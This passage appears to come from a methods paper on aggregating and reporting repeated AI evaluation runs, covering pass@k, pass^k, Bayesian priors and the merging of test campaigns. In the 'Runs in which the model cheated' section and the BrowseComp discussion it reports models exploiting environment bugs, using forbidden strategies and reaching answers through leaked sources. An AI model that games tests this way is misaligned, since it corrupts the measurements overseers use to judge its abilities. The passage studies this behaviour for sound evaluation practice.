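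Kaur reports that, according to the card, the problem appeared in about half of the sampled responses in one of the four cases. If that means two or three of the five, the total number of responses with the problem was between 5 and 18, which narrows the range only to 0.30–1.10 percent.

Even this range depends on the assumption about how five responses were combined into one verdict. If a prompt counted only when most of its responses were harmful, each of the other 324 prompts could have had up to two uncounted harmful responses. The rate per response could then be far above 1.22 percent.

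Kaur asks developers to report the number of harmful results and the number of trials in the same unit, along with the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses. This fix takes almost no extra work because the evaluator already has the numbers. In this case, the number of harmful responses to each of the 328 prompts would have been enough to calculate both rates and the correlation.

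Kaur's preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the nine disclosures reported how strongly the results were correlated. They date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review does not show whether reports on newer models are better. Kaur has left the full audit for separate publication.

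### Runs in which the model cheated

Evaluators also have to decide what to do with runs that did not test what they were meant to test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50 percent time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

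The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Dropping the runs in which a model cheated avoids counting them as successes or failures, but it gives the remaining runs more weight. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure and 80 percent if it counts as success. Dropping the six runs gives 50 percent, because each honest run then has a weight of a quarter instead of a tenth.

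The evaluator would also get 50 percent by assuming that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded in three of the six runs. That assumption is reasonable if the model cheats regardless of how the task is going. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the dropped runs would otherwise have failed, and 50 percent is too high.

Dropping crashed runs can inflate a score. If a model scores 60 percent on Terminal-Bench when the 5.8 percent of runs that crashed count as failures, dropping those runs would raise its score to 63.7 percent, although Anthropic found that most such runs would have failed anyway.

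Dropping runs in which the model cheated also changes how much each task counts. If the model cheats in every run of a task, the task is removed, which METR reports happened to several informative long tasks. Few others could replace them, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

A simplified example shows why losing them matters so much. Suppose a model succeeds in 90 percent of runs on one-hour tasks and 80 percent on four-hour tasks, and cheats in every run on 16-hour tasks. Each task length has the same number of runs, and the evaluator fits a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 percent.

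If cheating counts as failure, the success rate on the 16-hour tasks is zero and the horizon is about 5 hours. If the evaluator drops those runs, the curve is based only on the one-hour and four-hour tasks, and it falls so slowly that it does not reach 50 percent until about 43 hours, more than ten times the length of any remaining task. If cheating counts as success, the curve rises with task length and there is no horizon.

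METR's interval for the estimate that excludes the cheating runs has the same weakness. Its upper end is almost 900 times its lower end, compared with eight times when cheating counts as failure. METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judges from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities are not significantly beyond those of its strongest rivals.

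METR also believes that the agent program's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. If the evaluator drops the runs in which a model cheated, a change of wording can alter how much each task counts, even if the model's ability stays the same. Under the framework for medical trials, investigators should state in advance how they will handle events that change what an outcome means, and cheating is such an event.

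Another option is to fix the problem and repeat the run. For BrowseComp, a benchmark in which agents search the open web for obscure facts, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records both this method and the simpler one of marking suspect answers wrong. After the first results, an improved check flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

For a single agent, Anthropic marked three flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. For a group of agents working together, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Rerunning the questions without blocking the leaks would have been less informative, because the agents could have found the same leaked answers again.

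The size of the single-agent correction implies that the benchmark has about 1,250 questions. Marking all 11 answers wrong would therefore have given the group of agents a score of about 85.9 percent, and dropping those answers would have given about 86.7 percent. These treatments all differ by less than one percentage point because the flagged answers were fewer than 1 percent of the questions and every question has the same weight. In METR's test, by contrast, only a few tasks were long enough to determine the time horizon, and for several of them all the evidence came from runs with cheating.

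## Which aggregation rule answers which question

After deciding which runs count, an evaluator must combine them into one result. Suppose state i has n_i runs, of which c_i succeed, and a true success rate of p_i. In a capability test, runs of the same task usually share a state, which is whether the agent finds that task easy. In a test for a hidden defect, runs of the same system share a state, and a success is a clean run.

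| Rule | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per run | all successes / all runs | How often does a run in this collection succeed? |
| Mean per state | average of c_i/n_i | How often does a run succeed in a typical state? |
| pass@k | average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k | How often does at least one of k runs succeed? |
| pass^k | average of p_i^k | How often do all k runs succeed? |
| Any failure | flag the system if c_i < n_i | Has this system ever failed? |
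| Majority vote | accept if c_i > n_i/2 | What do most runs indicate? |
| Posterior probability | prior odds × likelihood ratio | How likely is it that this system has the defect? |

As in the medical trials, the two means differ only if the number of runs per state is related to the state's success rate. A shared state makes both means less certain but does not bias them. The other rules depend on how successes cluster within states, so the overall mean is not enough to calculate them.

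### Why powers of the mean mislead

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that have to work every time. It also notes that success rates differ by task, perhaps 90 percent on one and 50 percent on another. Raising the overall mean to the power k ignores these differences.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs on half of its tasks and in 10 percent on the other half. Its mean success rate is 0.5. The probability that it succeeds five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is

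½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 0.295

whereas 0.5⁵ is only 0.031. The probability of at least one success in five is

1 − (½ × 0.1⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵) = 0.705

whereas 1 − 0.5⁵ is 0.969. Nearly all the runs of five successes come from the easy tasks. If the agent has already succeeded four times on a task, the probability of a fifth success is 0.90, because the task is almost certainly an easy one.

For k of two or more, the mean of p_i^k is larger than the kth power of the mean unless every state has the same rate. Using powers of the mean therefore makes an agent look less consistent than it is and extra attempts look more useful than they are. Powers of the mean would be correct if each of the five runs were on a new, randomly chosen task.

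The agent in this example would have a pass@10 of 0.83 and a pass^10 of 0.17. According to Anthropic, pass@k approaches 100 percent by k = 10 and pass^k falls to 0, which is roughly true of a single task with a middling success rate but not of this agent.

The differences can be larger on real tasks. At the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues found on LeetCode (0.744), the beta-binomial model gives an agent with a mean of 0.6 a pass^5 of about 0.47 and a pass@5 of about 0.72. Treating the runs as independent would give 0.08 and 0.99.

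### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from n runs

If c of a task's n runs succeed, the unbiased estimates for that task are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The evaluator then averages the estimates over tasks. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, credit the pass@k estimator to the 2021 paper on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of programming problems. They credit pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers.

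The pass^k formula gives the share of all sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. Each set has probability p^k of containing only successes, so the share equals p^k on average. With six successes in ten runs, the pass^3 estimate is 20/120, or 0.167, and the pass@3 estimate is 1 − 4/120, or 0.967.

Cubing each task's observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average, whereas cubing the overall mean underestimates it. If a task's true rate is 0.6, the correct pass^3 is 0.216, but over many tests of ten runs each, the cubes of the observed rates would average 0.259. Chance makes some observed rates too high and others too low, and the high ones raise the average cube more than the low ones lower it.

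The estimators need at least k runs per task. With exactly k runs, each task's estimate is either 0 or 1. Hariri and colleagues warn that pass@k is particularly noisy when k is close to n, the number of runs.

The test runs must also be related to one another in the same way as the runs in use. In the earlier example where 75 percent of machines are healthy, testing each agent on one machine gives an average pass^3 of 75 percent. But if a customer's three runs go to three different machines, all three runs will succeed only 42 percent of the time.

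Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran GPT-4o 100 times on each of 41 data science questions. On the hard questions about supervised learning, it gave fully correct and failed answers about equally often. A hundred runs are enough to estimate pass^5 for one such question, but an estimate for data science questions in general is still based on a sample of 41 questions.

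### Any failure, majority vote and the posterior

Suppose a defective system produces a bad run 30 percent of the time, and a grader's false alarms make 1 percent of a sound system's runs look bad. One system in ten has the defect, and runs are independent given the state. If the developer flags every system with at least one bad run, the results depend heavily on the number of runs:

| Runs per system | Defective systems flagged | Sound systems flagged | Probability that a flagged system has the defect |
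|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 0.15 |

The any-failure rule suits behaviour so serious that one case is enough to decide the result, provided that someone confirms it. It is a poor basis for comparing systems with different numbers of runs. When runs share causes, repeating them does less to expose defects and also adds fewer false alarms. Further runs cannot reveal a defect whose trigger is missing, as in the earlier example, and if all of a system's false alarms come from one fault in the grader, further runs wrongly flag few additional sound systems.

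A majority vote has the opposite weakness. It would miss 85 percent of defective systems, because only 15 percent of them would produce bad results in at least five of their ten runs. As the grader experiments showed, voting corrects only mistakes that vary from run to run. For the agent with success rates of 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, a majority vote over five runs succeeds on 99 percent of the easy tasks and 1 percent of the hard ones, so the average is still 0.5.

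The posterior probability uses the number of bad runs. With one bad run in ten, the likelihood ratio is

(0.3 × 0.7⁹) / (0.01 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 1.3

and the probability of a defect rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. With two bad runs it rises to 0.86, and with none it falls to 0.003. The any-failure rule would treat one bad run and two bad runs alike, and a majority vote would dismiss both.

The posterior requires failure rates for both states, and the evaluator may know neither. One bad run in ten gives a posterior probability of 0.13 if the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, and 0.58 if it is 0.1 percent. If the runs are correlated given the state, the likelihoods must also account for that correlation.

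### A separate prior for each question

Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with a posterior distribution for the success rate. In the simplest version, every question has its own success rate with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n runs, the posterior for that question has

mean m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

variance = m(1 − m) / (n + 3)

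The model's score is the average of m over the questions, and its standard deviation is calculated from the sum of the variances. If answers can receive more than two grades, for example when "partly correct" is allowed, a Dirichlet prior extends the uniform prior to several categories.

If every question has the same number of runs, this method ranks models exactly as their average accuracy does, but it also measures uncertainty without relying on large samples. Hariri and colleagues compared rankings of 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 runs of each question. On two of the competitions, this method's ranking settled after about 44 and 27 runs on average, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. But they treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs as correct, which favours a rule that estimates the average. The pass@k ranking may be the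 right one, even if it differs from the ranking by average accuracy, for a user who can make several attempts and recognise a correct one.

The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the score on only the questions in the test. Suppose an agent gets nine of ten runs right on each of 15 questions and one of ten right on each of another 15. The method gives a score of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.019. As an estimate of the agent's score on new questions of the same kind, 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.074.

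The uniform prior also pulls estimated failure rates toward 50 percent. If a system has no failures in 300 runs, ten on each of 30 safety tests, a separate uniform prior for each test gives an estimated average failure rate of 1/12, or 8.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. Together, the 30 priors amount to a confident belief that the average failure rate is near 50 percent. A single uniform prior on a failure rate shared by all the tests would give 0.3 percent. The distortion is the same for every model, so it does not affect rankings, but it matters when a developer compares a failure rate with a safety threshold.

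An evaluator can instead build the prior from runs of an older version of the model. In simulations by Hariri and colleagues, a few old runs per question improved the ranking when new runs were scarce. Sixteen old runs per question made the ranking worse once more new runs were available, because the old results outweighed the new ones.

### A common prior for related states

*HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), assumes that states resemble one another. In one example, it models the number of correct answers in each domain, such as coding, as binomial with success rate p_j. The log-odds of p_j come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. This produces *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for a domain with little data towards the common level. A smaller τ makes the pull stronger.

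Each estimate is a posterior mean, given with the narrowest interval that contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the framework's estimates were 0.47 (0.44 to 0.49) on 1,257 coding items and 0.84 (0.83 to 0.85) on 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average over all items is about 0.78, because most of them test reasoning. The framework's overall estimate is midway between the two domain estimates, so it behaves like a mean per state, with domains as the states.

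The prior for τ in this example makes values above 0.2 unlikely, although the log-odds of the two domains differ by about 1.8. With thousands of items, the prior has little effect on each domain's estimated rate. But Luettgau and colleagues also recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the prior matters much more. Suppose each domain had 20 items, with 9 correct in one and 17 in the other. If τ is 0.1, the estimated rates are about 0.63 and 0.65. If τ is 1, they are about 0.48 and 0.80.

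Luettgau and colleagues respond to the common objection that priors are subjective by saying that stating an assumption explicitly lets others criticize it. They also recommend checking before the analysis whether the priors imply plausible results. This answer is fair if there is enough data to correct a poor prior, or if the evaluator shows the results under several priors.

Data from only a few states can't determine τ precisely. Even if an evaluator knew every state's rate exactly, two states would give a 95 percent confidence interval for τ from 0.45 to 32 times the observed standard deviation. With five states the interval would be 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, and with 30 it would be 0.8 to 1.3 times. More runs of the same states do not narrow these intervals, so the prior largely determines how much an evaluator can infer about the next state from a small set.

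Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies within the interval for the other. Under this rule, a lack of data can look like equivalence. A model with three successes in five runs has an interval of roughly 20 to 90 percent under a uniform prior. That contains the interval for a model with 800 successes in 1,000 runs, so the rule treats the two as equivalent even though their observed success rates are 60 and 80 percent.

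### Merging results from several campaigns

An evaluator with results from several rounds of testing has to decide which results to use before applying any of these rules. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, found that this decision can change a ranking. Sarkar ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt when asked repeatedly. Some pairs of model and prompt had more than one set of results because the data came from several campaigns with different time budgets.

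One reasonable rule is to keep the results from the campaign with the larger budget. Another is to keep the earliest results and use later ones only for prompts not yet covered. Switching from the first rule to the second changed the results of four of the eight models and the ranks of three, including one that rose from sixth to fourth. The share of model–prompt pairs with perfectly consistent results fell from 27.6 to 20.5 percent.

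Sarkar considers neither rule wrong but faults the original analysis for not recording which one it used. A first attempt to measure the effect understated it because it replaced only one model's results instead of applying the second rule to every model.

The ranking was unstable even under a single merging rule. When Sarkar resampled the prompts, the last-placed model stayed last in 99 percent of the samples, but the top two each kept their place in only 68 percent. The top model's score depended on three prompts, and the runner-up's on 22.

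### The case for and against one default

A standard default rule would make results comparable and stop evaluators from choosing a rule after seeing the results. Without one, a developer could truthfully advertise the agent with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 as having a pass@5 of 70 percent, a mean of 50 percent or a pass^5 of 30 percent.

A default also makes sound methods easy to use. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software package that takes a table of results for each item and can compute confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related results. When Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Some of these gaps might have been significant if the models' answers had been matched question by question, but Chandrahas had only the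 overall scores.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes another package, which prioritizes confidence intervals over significance tests and comparisons on the same items over comparisons on different ones. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points, but 15 runs of one system would meet that minimum if the analyst entered each run as a separate data point.

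The main argument against a default rule is that the rules answer different questions, so any single choice will be wrong for some decisions. Software also can't detect from a table of scores that a developer ordered extra runs after a bad one. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* says the software is intended for people who have already explored their data and the candidate models.

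These arguments support a default data format and a default basis for error bars, but not a default headline figure. Evaluators could always publish the number of runs and successes for each state and base their error bars on states, then choose the aggregation rule according to the decision being made.

### Choosing a rule and reporting it

| Decision | Rule | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Release one system | Posterior probability of the defect | Failure rates for both defective and sound systems |
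| Estimate harm per use | Mean per run | Runs sampled in proportion to real use |
| Compare graders | Mean loss per state | The same fixed number of sessions for every system |
| Certify reliability | pass^k | k equal to the number of successes in a row that users need |
| Offer several attempts | pass@k | A way to recognise the successful attempt |
| Decide whether to investigate | Any failure | A known false-alarm rate and equal numbers of runs |

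A fixed number of sessions works well for comparing graders because graders with and without memory then both do best by reporting the state-weighted probability, as derived earlier. A release decision also needs a threshold based on how serious each kind of mistake would be, as in the earlier example.

Whichever rule evaluators choose, readers need six pieces of information to interpret the result:

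- the unit, such as a response, a run, a task or a system, with the same unit in the numerator and the denominator;
- the number of states, after any exclusions;
- the number of runs for each state;
- the stopping rule, including what led to extra runs and how the evaluator merged separate campaigns;
- the weighting of runs and states in the average;
- the correlation between runs that share a state, and what else those runs had in common.

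If an evaluator publishes the number of runs and successes for each state, readers can calculate both means and estimate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs. They cannot work out the stopping rule from these counts, because ten successes in ten runs look the same whether the developer planned ten runs or would have kept testing until a series had no failures.
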